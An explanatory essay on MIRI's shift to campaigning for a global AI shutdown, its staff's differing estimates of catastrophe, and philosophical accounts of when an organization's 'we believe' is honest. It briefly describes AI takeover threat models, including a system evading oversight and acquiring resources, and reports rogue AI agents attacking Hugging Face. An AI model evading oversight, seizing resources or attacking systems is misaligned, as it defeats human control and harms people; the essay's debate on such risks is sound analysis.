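# Speaking with one voice when staff disagree: MIRI's call for an AI shutdown and the honesty of organizational positions

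## How MIRI came to campaign for a shutdown, 2023 to 2025

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that campaigns for governments to halt the development of the most capable AI systems. It spent most of its first two decades on technical research, then turned to public persuasion in 2023. Since then, its one message to politicians and the public has been that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone, so the world must stop before anyone builds it. MIRI's staff share this demand but don't all agree on the odds of catastrophe. This makes MIRI a useful case for asking when an organization can honestly state one confident position if its members are confident to different degrees.

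*Superintelligence*, which MIRI also calls smarter-than-human AI, means an AI system that outperforms the best humans at essentially every intellectual task. The *alignment problem* is the problem of giving such a system goals compatible with what humans value. According to *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings* (IBTimes UK, 2026), MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argues that a capable enough system could develop objectives that conflict with human interests, evade oversight and acquire the resources to operate on its own. MIRI thinks that AI companies will probably build superintelligence before anyone solves the alignment problem.

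A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a claim, given as a probability. *P(doom)* is the informal name for someone's credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024), recalls in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, opened a forum on AI by asking the guests for their p(doom). The answers are hard to compare unless each guest also names an outcome, a period and any conditions. Suppose one guest thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a company builds superintelligence with present methods this century, and a 95 per cent chance that everyone dies if one does. Leaving other routes to extinction aside, her p(doom) for the century is 0.5 × 0.95, or 47.5 per cent. A second guest agrees with her about the danger but expects governments to step in, and puts the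 chance that a company builds it at 20 per cent. His p(doom) is therefore 19 per cent.

### Two decades of research

MIRI has reversed itself before. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. He assumed that greater intelligence would lead to greater morality. Within about three years he decided this was completely wrong, and the institute moved to what people now call alignment. According to MIRI's *About MIRI*, it then built a community around the blog LessWrong, turned to foundational mathematics in 2013, and moved to a more engineering-heavy programme in 2017.

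In December 2020 Soares, then the executive director, wrote that the 2017 programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Their loss of hope was enough to settle the matter for the organization. MIRI spent the next two years looking for other plans and writing up its leaders' increasingly grim view of the situation.

### The TIME article and a new leadership, 2023

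On 29 March 2023 an open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. TIME magazine published Yudkowsky's response, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (Yudkowsky, 2023), the same day. He called the six-month pause better than nothing but said he had not signed because the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He argued that AI research would not meet even the engineering standards for a road bridge, that the capabilities of AI systems were far ahead of anyone's understanding of them, and that nobody had a plan. "If we actually do this, we are all going to die," he wrote (quoted in Slashdot, 2023). He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, the long computations that produce a model, under an enforceable international agreement.

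The article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and led to a question at a White House press briefing, according to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). Some of the attention was hostile. One reader, commenting on a copy of the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, took Yudkowsky to be asking governments to commit in advance to military strikes, even against nuclear powers. A version of the article on LessWrong included several added clarifications of the policy.

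MIRI adopted Yudkowsky's TIME article as its own after it was published. The byline named only Yudkowsky and described him as the head of research at MIRI. By October, MIRI was calling the article "our piece in TIME magazine" on its blog, and in its April 2024 newsletter it credited the article with having "kicked off our new wave of public outreach".

That October, *Announcing MIRI's new CEO and leadership team* (2023) reported that Bourgon, until then chief operating officer, had replaced Soares as head of the organization, on trial from February and officially from June. Soares became president. Yudkowsky became chair of the board, a title meant to reflect "the de facto reality that his views get a large weight" in MIRI's strategy. Soares attributed the handover partly to low morale, as he had seen few hopeful paths in recent years. He also thought Bourgon was better placed to use the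 political openings that public attention to AI had created.

The three men disagreed about which technical research looked most promising, so MIRI let the board give each of them his own budget. Separate projects can run at the same time, but this approach doesn't work for demands on governments, because a legislator who hears a different demand from each of three MIRI leaders can't tell what MIRI as an organization wants.

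### Policy and communications above research

Bourgon published his strategy update on LessWrong on 5 January 2024. It gave MIRI three objectives: an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, public communication in support of that agreement, and a continuing research portfolio. The halt would last until human understanding had changed drastically and governments could keep such systems away from malicious or careless users. Bourgon expected policy and communications to take priority over research from then on. Lisa Thiergart, the research manager, disagreed with that choice in a footnote.

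MIRI arrived at this ranking by comparing two options it thought unlikely to succeed, an enforceable international halt and a technical solution. It had long considered a halt so difficult that it preferred to bet on technical research, even though progress was slow. Then GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 turned out to be more impressive than some of the staff had expected. This made it seem more plausible to them that someone could build lethal AI with few or no further algorithmic advances, which would leave less time for research. Meanwhile, the public and politicians reacted to talk of extinction more reasonably than MIRI had predicted. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent scientists in the field, spoke out, and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war.

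Even so, Bourgon said that policy efforts seemed to MIRI "very unlikely to save us", though every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to. This judgment about what might work is compatible with near certainty about the danger.

Several readers on LessWrong doubted the research half of the comparison. One pointed out that conceptual breakthroughs often come suddenly, as Einstein's did, and guessed that only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, which is thin evidence that the problem is hopeless. The objection has some force, because anyone who gives research better odds than MIRI's leaders did can accept everything they say about the danger and still put research first. Another reader worried that if MIRI based its message on alignment being hard, and the next few years brought real or apparent progress, nobody would listen to its other warnings. MIRI's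 side replied that the message did not rest on that premise alone, and that MIRI wanted to keep the premise because it was true and because MIRI's own view depended on it.

### The communications strategy of May 2024

Gretta Duleba, a former Google engineering manager who had joined MIRI in 2023 to lead its communications, published *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* on 29 May 2024. Under the heading "Shut it Down", she wrote that the objective was to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI systems (the most capable ones) worldwide before it is too late. She added in a footnote that never building smarter-than-human AI would be a tragedy. MIRI wants humanity to build it once someone knows how to do so safely.

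Duleba's strategy starts from the view that policymakers trade concessions, which would turn a bill strong enough to keep humanity alive into a weak compromise. She wrote that they will pass and enforce strong enough laws if and only if they come to understand that misaligned smarter-than-human systems would kill everyone, "including their children". This is a very strong claim, because it makes understanding both necessary and sufficient for adequate law. Most of the strategy depends on it, but Duleba offered no evidence for either part.

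MIRI also has a smaller request, the "off-switch", in case persuasion takes too long. Governments and laboratories would plan now for a halt they might order later, set up international controls on the computing power that AI development needs, and agree on a quick procedure for using them. Even a minister who thinks MIRI is probably wrong could want this option. In January, Bourgon had already called the off-switch the best policy to pursue where the political will for a moratorium is missing.

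MIRI's main audience was policymakers and their staff. Since many of them could not check MIRI's claims, Duleba also wanted to reach their advisers, especially people with experience in national security. She did not expect to convince a large majority of officially recognized AI experts, and did not think it necessary. The general public mattered because elected politicians want to please their voters. Most of the material would therefore be elementary, but she also wanted to keep arguing with technical specialists, which she called "putting ourselves on trial", partly because they could hold MIRI to a high standard.

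Several people had advised her to be more diplomatic. She declined, and gave three reasons for bluntness:

- Many other organizations already take the pragmatic road. Many of their staff agree with MIRI in private and put out a "watered-down version" in public, which leaves a gap for someone candid.
- Audiences are tired of political theatre and know when someone is manipulating them.
- MIRI asks for so much that only "the full unvarnished message" could move anyone to do it. Duleba thought this probably the most important reason.

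"We are simply telling the truth as we know it," she wrote of the policy as a whole. Yet all three reasons concern what will work, and she said outright that MIRI speaks this way because it gives the best chance of success. Telling the truth for tactical reasons is not dishonest. The complaint that staff at other organizations believe one thing in private and publish another matters more, because it would also apply to MIRI if its own staff were privately less sure than they sound in what they publish.

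Duleba distinguished lasting "rock" material, such as books and websites, from "wave" material that responds to the news, and decided to start with the rock material. She planned a short book for general readers and a detailed online reference for the complications the book had to leave out. MIRI would not organize protests, though some of its staff join them as individuals. It also would not build demonstrations of frightening AI, because by the time anyone could demonstrate the capabilities that worry MIRI most, it would be too late.

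MIRI also did not want to make Yudkowsky more famous. His time, energy and endurance were already a bottleneck, and Duleba hoped to "invest heavily in a spokesperson who is not Eliezer" if she could find the right person. She wanted her first hires to be excellent communicators who kept to valid arguments and were also "aligned with MIRI's perspective", a combination she found rare.

The team grew anyway, from two people to five by the end of April 2024, and this revealed a disagreement. Mitchell Howe, one of the new writers, reports in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* that staff agreed about the nature of the problem and the need for a global halt, but had surprisingly different views about what audiences think and how persuasion leads to policy. Duleba had concluded by that spring that these differences were a major obstacle to finishing anything.

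### The book, and MIRI in late 2026

The short book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, appeared in September 2025. Its central claim is that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and current understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Yudkowsky and Soares insist that they are not exaggerating. The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. Some reviewers called it essential, while others dismissed it. MIRI (2025) quoted the claim in its December fundraising appeal as its own account of "the big picture". A draft treaty came out alongside the book, and MIRI's governance team followed it with a fuller draft of an international agreement in November. MIRI was still looking for more spokespeople.

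The campaign has since gained money and listeners. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), it raised $3.4 million of the $6 million it had sought, then received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, which roughly tripled its reserves. Perrigo reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) that by September 2026 there were bills in the United States and Britain to ban superintelligent AI. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the book persuaded a congressman, Greg Casar, and quotes Soares on a meeting in Washington with one representative at which about six members turned up with urgent questions. Casar's case is some evidence for Duleba's theory that blunt speech can reach lawmakers, because on Mowshowitz's account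 the book had won him over before rogue AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face and before Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in alarm. The rush of meetings came after those two events, so it is hard to know how much of it MIRI's bluntness produced.

### The people behind "we believe"

Duleba used the phrase "we believe" four times in her strategy, for the claims that nothing short of a worldwide shutdown will prevent misaligned AI from destroying humanity, that persuading governments is the most viable path, that her plan is the way to do that, and that pragmatic speech will fail. She gave no probability for any of these claims. One LessWrong reader had to infer from MIRI's messaging that several people there put the chance of doom this century above 80 per cent if there is no global pause.

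Writing about timing in January, Bourgon had been more careful to show whose views "we" covered and how much they differed. He wrote that "we expect" artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches humans across the board) in a median of nine years, based on a poll of most of MIRI's researchers. He added that the mean was 14.6 years and that one researcher had answered 52 years.

In the same update he described MIRI as a place for people who "share a loose set of intuitions", and said he did not want to build more content than that into the organization. This is hard to reconcile with MIRI hiring for its "perspective" and telling governments that everyone will die. MIRI's other statements vary in both speaker and strength. *The Problem* (2024) sets out "our position" but attributes the forecast of catastrophe to "MIRI's research scientists". A 2026 MIRI post calls catastrophe "the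 most likely outcome" of building superhuman AI with present methods, a much weaker claim than the book's. Soares told an interviewer in October 2026 that he puts extinction from AI within a decade above 50 per cent and does not think it inevitable. That is consistent with the book, because his estimate includes the chance that nobody builds superhuman AI, while the book's claim is about what happens if someone does.

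MIRI has begun to mark some of these differences. It publishes a "MIRI Single Author Series", whose pieces represent the beliefs of their named authors, and in 2026 it issued a piece by Aaron Scher, a researcher on its governance team, that Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed "on behalf of MIRI". Readers can see from the endorsement who is answerable for the text, but not whose beliefs "we believe" describes. If the phrase covers every member of staff, one doubter would make it false, and if it covers only the three leaders, a lawmaker could mistake it for the considered view of the whole research institute.

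## What MIRI's staff and former staff have said they believe

MIRI's staff can disagree with its message in three ways. They can think catastrophe is less likely than the message suggests, have more hope that technical alignment research will succeed in time, or share MIRI's pessimism on both points but think it should do something other than campaign for a shutdown. A lawmaker needs to know which kind of disagreement a staff member has, because the third kind is no reason to doubt the danger. For example, a researcher might think catastrophe is almost certain but would rather write safety standards than books.

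Apart from two small polls, the evidence consists of individuals' remarks in interviews, footnotes and comment threads. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a project that interviewed 17 experts, started from the observation that many opinions in the field exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations, and the same is probably true of MIRI.

### How likely catastrophe is

In May 2021, almost two years before the TIME article, Rob Bensinger of MIRI surveyed people who worked on long-term risks from AI. Bensinger (2021), in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, reports that he sent it to about 117 people and that 44 replied. They included researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy and two academic centres. He asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be drastically less than it could have been, for each of two reasons:

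- humanity does not do enough technical AI safety research;
- AI systems do not do what the people deploying them wanted or intended.

To explain the question about research, Bensinger asked people to imagine a world that put a huge effort into safety. In his example, ten thousand top researchers, run as fast computer emulations, work on the problem for 200 subjective years before anyone builds AGI. A respondent who thought even this effort might fail could give a lower answer to the question about research than to the question about deployers' intentions.

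Five respondents gave MIRI as their employer. Their answers to the question about deployers' intentions were 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 per cent. All five are far above the survey's median of 30 per cent, but they also differ widely. The most hopeful of the five left a 34 per cent chance of avoiding the loss, seventeen times the 2 per cent left by the least hopeful.

Replies from five people who chose to respond are weak evidence about MIRI in 2021, and weaker evidence about the organization that began campaigning two years later. Bensinger had asked 17 people at MIRI. Seventeen of the survey's respondents did not name an employer, so some of them may also have been MIRI staff. He warned that people's views might have affected whether they replied, and that some might have leaned towards high answers because they knew that he worked at MIRI and gave high answers himself. A reader of *Existential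 risk from AI survey results* on the Effective Altruism Forum also suspected that the survey had attracted or encouraged high estimates, but could not say how.

In 2022 some readers had the impression that everyone on MIRI's research team gave humanity less than a 5 per cent chance of success. The sample is tiny, but three of the five answers are enough to show that this was not true in 2021.

The survey also asked about losing much of the future's potential value, not about extinction specifically. One respondent, who answered 20 per cent to both questions, had split the difference between a future that is great but could have been far better and one in which the world is destroyed. Another, who answered 98 and 96 per cent, allowed a remote chance that someone would salvage a small part of the future's value. Bensinger published these comments without naming the respondents' employers. Someone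 could give a very high answer to his question and still think it less likely that everyone dies.

Bensinger also used the survey to check his 2017 prediction that at least 80 per cent of the safety researchers at MIRI and four other organizations would assign a probability above 10 per cent to a claim much like his question about research. Of the 19 researchers who named one of those organizations in the survey, 11 (58 per cent) did. He attributed the shortfall partly to changes in the field since 2017, but said it also cast doubt on his prediction. The result is a reason to be cautious about any insider's impression of what colleagues think, and most of what is known about opinion inside MIRI since 2021 comes from such impressions. Neither of MIRI's two 2024 strategy documents reports a newer staff poll on the odds of catastrophe, and there may not be one.

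In a newspaper's paraphrase from 2014, Soares gave humanity a 5 per cent chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. He became more hopeful for a while after a conference in Puerto Rico, where the spirit of cooperation impressed him, but then turned gloomy again. Asked in 2025 what the title of his book meant, he said that if anyone builds superintelligence, "the most likely outcome" is that literally everybody on the planet dies, according to Persuasion's *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*. Someone who put the chance at 60 per cent could truthfully say that, and so could someone who put it at 99. A commenter on MIRI's communications strategy understood Soares to put the chance of doom above 80 per cent because several separate routes lead there, but did not know what the routes were.

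Soares gave his most recent figure, "more than 50%" for extinction within a decade, in an interview with Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, published on 21 October 2026 in Thompson's series The Most Interesting Thing in AI. IBTimes UK describes the figure as his personal estimate. Mint's *‘I don't save for retirement now’* quotes him as saying that "we probably don't have a decade on the clock".

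This estimate suggests that MIRI's president thinks its campaign for a shutdown will probably fail. AI can kill everyone within ten years only if someone builds a lethal system in that time, which an effective shutdown would prevent. So anyone who puts the chance of extinction by then above 50 per cent must also think that an effective shutdown will probably not come in time. The president campaigns anyway because he does not think failure is certain. Bourgon's remark in 2024 that policy efforts were very unlikely to save humanity is consistent with this.

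It is less clear whether Soares has become more pessimistic. RNZ's *Could AI end up killing us?* (2025) paraphrases him as calling it a good bet that someone born today is likelier to die from something AI does than to finish high school, which is about 18 years away. A year later he gave better than even odds that AI would kill humanity within ten years. But he could have made both statements if he already thought in 2025 that humanity probably had less than ten years.

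A second report in Mint contrasts Soares's figure with lower ones, including an estimate of "more than 10%" from Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic. The two men may not disagree, because Soares's estimate is also more than 10%. Mint gives no reasons for Hubinger's estimate. IBTimes UK warns readers to check what Hubinger originally said, and what period he meant, before comparing his estimate with anyone else's.

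In early 2026, Liron Shapira interviewed Harlan Stewart, who works on MIRI's communications team, for *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, an episode of the podcast Doom Debates. Stewart put the overall chance that superintelligent AI will kill everyone "somewhere between sixty and ninety percent". He gave a range to make clear that he was stating a belief rather than a measurement. He separated this from the chance of disaster if a superintelligence sprang up tomorrow from current methods, which he thought was "probably over ninety percent". He said most of his optimism comes from the possibility that nobody will build one that way.

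Shapira then asked Stewart for a single number on a different question, the chance that in a couple of decades the universe will have less value ahead of it than behind it. Stewart said 75 per cent. That is the midpoint of the range he had given earlier for extinction, so he may have been repeating that answer. Shapira noted on air that Stewart was speaking for himself and not for MIRI.

Max Harms, who has worked on alignment at MIRI since 2017, prefers not to give a number. In a late 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, he said that the book was "pretty close" to his own view. He saw "a little bit of difference in perspective" but definitely agreed with its thesis. He thought it straightforward that a godlike superintelligence could wipe out humanity, but called it "more debatable" how an AI comparable to a human genius in a data centre would take over the world.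 He saw a lot of risk in either case.

In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Harms writes that he, Yudkowsky and Soares are all very pessimistic because they have spent years looking for solutions and found none. He thinks a non-expert who finishes the book about as pessimistic as its authors is making an error, since no single book on a wild and controversial topic should make anyone extremely confident. This is awkward for Duleba's strategy, which depends on policymakers coming to understand that superintelligence would kill everyone. If Harms is right, a lawmaker who has read only the book should be worried but well short of certain.

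Harms detests the p(doom) meme, largely because he thinks it wiser to discuss ideas than to ask whether someone holds the right probabilities. He was replying to a blogger, Bentham's Bulldog, who had put extinction or permanent disempowerment from misaligned AI at 2.6 per cent. The blogger broke the catastrophe into five stages:

1. Someone builds superintelligent AI (90 per cent).
2. Ordinary training fails to align it (30 per cent).
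3. Better alignment methods fail as well (30 per cent).
4. No near miss frightens the world into shutting it down (40 per cent).
5. The AI is able to defeat humanity (80 per cent).

Each probability assumes that the earlier stages have happened, and the product is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 0.026. Harms objects that people tend to give every stage a middling probability, forget how much one failure should raise their estimate of the next, and leave out other routes to the same end. To show that plausible-looking numbers at each step can produce almost any total, he uses the same method to reach a high probability of extinction. If humanity has a 99 per cent chance of surviving superintelligence in any given year, its chance of dying out within a hundred years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. He does not offer this as his own estimate.

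Some MIRI staff seem to be less pessimistic than Soares, Stewart or Harms. In another online exchange, a staff member wrote that some people at MIRI had a significantly lower p(doom), and did not expect them to tell the public that AI is going to kill everyone by default. The comment gave no names or figures. If the comment is accurate, MIRI's public statements will give outsiders a skewed impression of what its staff believe, because those with the most doubts will leave the bluntest claims to others.

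### Whether technical work can help in time

The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* reports an autumn 2023 poll of MIRI's researchers on when AGI will arrive. A majority expected it in under ten years. The mean was 14.6 years, but this included one answer of 52 years. The update does not give the number of respondents, so it is hard to tell how much that answer raised the mean. The other answers would average 10.4 years if ten people responded and 12.6 if twenty did. In either case, at least one other person must have expected AGI to take more than ten years.

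The poll covered when AGI will arrive, not what it will do. The researcher who answered 52 years may be as sure as Yudkowsky that AGI would kill everyone. But that researcher has a much better reason to keep funding alignment research, because five decades would give it more time to succeed.

Bourgon wrote in a footnote that people at MIRI had "different levels of hope" about research. Soares and Yudkowsky had very little. They believed humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. It should first make people smarter, for example by uploading (copying human minds into computers), and leave the alignment problem to those smarter people. Yudkowsky had written in late 2021 that he saw no "way out through hard work alone".

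Harms, by contrast, researches alignment every day. He works on *corrigibility*, which means making an AI put following instructions and accepting changes to itself ahead of almost any other goal. He describes MIRI's greatest hope as a global ban that slows AI development enough for alignment research to catch up. He also denies that Yudkowsky and Soares look down on such research. He believes they consider it hugely important, though they may think some of the current work is wasteful, insufficient or dangerous.

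All three want a ban, but they seem to want it for different purposes. Harms wants time for alignment researchers like himself to become "less confused and helpless", whereas the plan in Bourgon's footnote was to hand the problem to people with enhanced minds. A government would need to know which plan a ban was meant to serve, because the second could take much longer and would need its own research programme.

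In the discussion below Bourgon's update, someone answering for MIRI pointed out that Soares, unlike Yudkowsky, had not flatly called alignment extremely difficult, so he might be less surprised by a breakthrough. The commenter added that "some other MIRI folks are much more optimistic than Nate". Like the comment about p(doom), this is an impression of unnamed colleagues and deserves the same caution. The commenter also admitted that without the premise that nobody will solve alignment in time, they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention". By that reasoning, the more optimistic colleagues should be less keen on a shutdown, unless they have some other argument for it.

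Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who used to work with Yudkowsky and Soares, disagrees with them mainly about what could go right before superintelligence arrives. Shlegeris (2025), in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, reviews their book and thanks Bourgon, among others, for comments. He is fairly sympathetic to the claim that if someone builds superintelligence with techniques like today's, everyone dies. His main complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares move back and forth between this claim and the bare title, which has no such condition. He reconstructs the argument they need to get from one to the other:

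1. If anyone built superintelligence with current techniques in a world like today's, everyone would die.
2. Superintelligence may instead arrive in a very different world, perhaps decades from now, after researchers have spent years working with powerful but weaker AI.
3. These differences do not change the outcome.
4. Therefore everyone will die.

Shlegeris rejects the third step and says the book offers almost no defence of it. He thinks there will be many opportunities to reduce the risk in the years before superintelligence, and that most of the effort should go into using them. He expects, for instance, that researchers will have seen their systems take unintended actions with noticeably bad consequences, and will know far more about getting AI systems to do things. This is the main reason he disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about how likely an AI takeover is and what to do about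 it.

When he worked with them, he took them to be arguing that superintelligence would arrive in a world much like the present one. He was making that argument himself about five years before the review, but then began to change his mind about how quickly AI will go from roughly human ability to far beyond it (the "takeoff speed"). If the change is slow, people have time to learn from weaker systems. He now thinks Yudkowsky and Soares no longer rely on a sudden change either, which is why they need the third step.

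Shlegeris also has doubts about the conditional version. He thinks the arguments for it are much stronger when applied to wildly intelligent AI than to AI that is barely superhuman, which is close to the distinction Harms drew. He is not convinced that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone while taking over. He gives no probability for any of this. He still regards the risk as substantial, and would fully support a weaker message that nobody can be confident humanity will survive and that AI developers are not on track to show that the chance of extinction is extremely low.

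After MIRI published its communications strategy in May 2024, a critic posted a summary of what he took MIRI to believe. Another former employee called it a good enough quick summary of their own beliefs, but objected to "how confident and specific" many parts were. They thought many of the claims could be wrong and the outcome still bad. They also asked the critic, who put the danger below 20 per cent, why that was not enough for him to want AI research shut down. So a person can be less certain than MIRI sounds about how AI will go wrong and still see a strong case for the shutdown it calls for.

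### What MIRI should do

In a footnote to the January 2024 strategy, Lisa Thiergart disagreed with her colleagues about MIRI's priorities. She did not estimate the danger or suggest that they had exaggerated it. She agreed that MIRI's communications and policy work could contribute to effective regulation in the short term. But she thought that research was what MIRI did best compared with other organizations, and that it should remain a substantial focus in the medium to long term, with more staff for empirical work.

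She wanted research that regulators could use, such as work on safety standards and on how to regulate AI scientifically with measurable criteria, which she considered a priority for the next year or two. She thought MIRI could also use its experience in mathematical foundations to develop theory for this purpose. In her view, the debate lacked rigorous technical arguments, ideally supported by experiments, for scientific advisers to governments, regulators and decision makers at AI companies. She considered this more serious than the lack of philosophical arguments for the public, and thought MIRI might be unusually well placed to provide such technical arguments.

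She also disagreed with the strategy's theory of how change happens. She expected more from influencing AI companies and building an academic consensus than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. Duleba's later strategy instead ranked policymakers first and treated expert consensus as unnecessary. A reader could accept everything MIRI says about extinction and still side with Thiergart, because they disagree about how politics works. The differences that held up MIRI's writers in spring 2024 were also about persuasion.

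Shlegeris goes further and opposes the demand itself. He calls the part of the book about countermeasures somewhere "between okay and awful". The book proposes banning or restricting clusters of AI chips, perhaps as small as eight. He does not think this is a good policy to push for, and finds relatively incremental measures much more promising. He also doubts that Yudkowsky and Soares are good public representatives for AI safety, partly because he thinks they know too little about experimental machine learning to persuade informed audiences. He would still happily recommend the book to a general reader, because he knows of nothing half as good at making the basic case that AI may turn out misaligned.

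### The answers side by side

The table lists the statements that come with a name, a date or a poll behind them.

| Who | When | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five MIRI respondents to Bensinger's survey | May 2021 | Will the future lose much of its potential value because AI systems do not do what their deployers intended? | 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98% |
| Most MIRI researchers | Autumn 2023 | How many years until AGI? | Median 9, mean 14.6, one answer of 52 |
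| Thiergart | January 2024 | Should policy and communications take priority over research? | No, not in the medium to long term |
| Shlegeris (former colleague) | September 2025 | Is the book's title true without conditions? | Not persuaded; no figure |
| Soares, to Persuasion | 2025 | What happens if anyone builds superintelligence? | Everyone dying is "the most likely outcome" |
| Soares, as RNZ paraphrased him | October 2025 | Is someone born today likelier to die from AI or to finish high school? | To die from AI |
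| Harms, to 80,000 Hours | Late 2025 | Does he agree with the book's thesis? | Yes; no figure |
| Stewart, to Shapira | Early 2026 | Will superintelligent AI kill everyone (no period given)? | 60 to 90% |
| Stewart, to Shapira | Early 2026 | Would a superintelligence made with current methods cause a disaster? | Probably over 90% |
| Stewart, to Shapira | Early 2026 | Will the universe, in a couple of decades, have less value ahead of it than behind it? | 75% |
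| Soares, to Thompson | October 2026 | Will humanity be gone within ten years? | More than 50% |

The 2021 answers concern lost value, so they can't be compared with any of the extinction figures. Stewart's 75 per cent also concerns value, but the baseline is different. Bensinger's respondents compared the future with what it could have been, while Shapira compared it with the past. The timing poll can't be converted into odds of catastrophe.

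Stewart's 60 to 90 per cent and Soares's "more than 50%" are not directly comparable, because Stewart set no time limit and Soares's figure covers only ten years. Soares could still be more pessimistic than Stewart about the century as a whole. The most comparable statements are Stewart's "over ninety percent" and what Soares told Persuasion, since both concern what happens once someone has built superintelligence. But Stewart was asked about a disaster under current methods, while Soares was talking about the death of everyone on Earth.

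## Whose belief counts as the organization's belief

Soares, Stewart and Harms speak for themselves when they discuss the odds. But when MIRI writes "we believe" in a document, readers need a rule for deriving the organization's belief from the beliefs of individual people before they can check the claim. Philosophers use the term *group belief* for what an organization or other group itself believes, and they disagree about the rule. Even if the staff and their opinions stay the same, "MIRI believes this" can be true under one rule and false under another.

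### What most members believe

The simplest rule is that a group believes a claim if and only if all or most of its members do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* calls this the simple summative account. It traces the general approach to Anthony Quinton, who argued in 1975 that to describe a group's attitudes is to describe the attitudes of most of its members. A lawmaker who reads "we believe" on a research institute's website probably takes it to mean that all or most of the staff believe the claim.

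Some groups seem to hold views that none of their members hold. Schwengerer (2022), in *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief*, describes a board that settles on Maggie as the best candidate for a job, although every director had ranked her second or third. *When Do Groups Know*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes a jury that has to ignore hearsay. Because of the hearsay, every juror privately believes the defendant is guilty, but the jury seems justified in believing he is innocent based on the evidence it may use.

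*Group Belief*, a defence of a minimal summative account, answers counterexamples of this kind by distinguishing belief from acceptance. A group accepts a claim when it decides to treat it as settled for some purpose, whereas nobody can simply decide to believe something. The distinction is convincing in Maggie's case, since the board only needs to offer her the job. MIRI could likewise accept the shutdown as its official demand without any view about what its staff believe. But when it tells governments that nothing less will save humanity, it makes a claim about the world, and readers will expect somebody at MIRI to believe it.

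### What members jointly accept

Margaret Gilbert, who named the summative account, thinks it misdescribes what people ordinarily mean. Gilbert's *Modelling collective belief* (1987) proposed a *joint acceptance* model, in which a group believes what its members have together accepted as the group's view. Townsend's *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief* quotes Gilbert's later formula, in which the members must be "jointly committed to believe that p as a body", where p is any claim and "as a body" means roughly "as a unit". According to a review of Gilbert's book *Joint Commitment*, people come to share a goal in this way when each expresses readiness to be committed to it and all know that the others have done so.

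In *Remarks on collective belief* (1994), Gilbert argues that a joint commitment obliges a group's members not to speak in certain ways. This would explain why people feel entitled to rebuke a member who contradicts the group.

Many versions of the account require acceptance only from the *operative members*, the people with a say in the group's decisions. Schwengerer gives the example of workers in an Apple store, who belong to Apple but do not decide what Apple believes. At MIRI the operative members might be Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky, perhaps with Duleba for the communications strategy. If they openly adopted the strategy as MIRI's view, "we believe" became true when they did so, even if every researcher had private doubts.

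Jennifer Lackey, a philosopher at Northwestern University, thinks this makes group belief much too easy to acquire. Her main example, which OUPblog also carried, is a version of the tobacco company Philip Morris. Its directors have seen the evidence that smoking is addictive and causes lung cancer, and they believe it. Because of the money at stake, they jointly accept, as the company's official position, that smoking is neither highly addictive nor harmful, and they print this in its advertisements. Most people would call that a lie. But a liar has to disbelieve what he says, and according to the joint acceptance account, the company believes the claim because its directors have jointly accepted it. The account would therefore let any board avoid lying by jointly accepting a claim before publishing it.

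Schwengerer accepts that the company in this example is not lying, but argues that people can still blame it for how it formed its belief. If the company as a group possesses the scientific evidence, its belief conflicts with that evidence. If only the individual directors possess it, because they have jointly refused to admit the studies as evidence for the group, then the company lacks evidence that a tobacco company ought to have. This keeps the theory consistent, but loses a distinction the public needs. A smoker who reads the advertisement wants to know whether the people who saw the studies think cigarettes are safe, and the directors know that they themselves do not.

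In *94th Joint Session of the Mind Association and Aristotelian Society* (July 2020), Lackey and Bright discussed the objection online with other philosophers. Bill Wringe, the moderator, suggested that a group's joint acceptance of a claim should count as belief only if the group does not also act in ways that make most sense if it believes the opposite. For example, Philip Morris looked for evidence that would confuse the question of whether its product was harmful, which would be odd for a company that thought it harmless. Lackey replied that very good liars behave exactly as believers do. She added that believers also sometimes act against their beliefs. She believes scuba diving is safe and lets her daughter take lessons, but is sometimes too frightened to dive herself.

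By Wringe's test, MIRI's behaviour is some evidence that it believes AI is dangerous, but poor evidence of how confident it is. An organization that secretly thought AI was safe would have had little reason to put research second to a political campaign that it expected to fail. But the campaign makes as much sense for people who put the chance of catastrophe at 70 per cent as for people who put it at 98.

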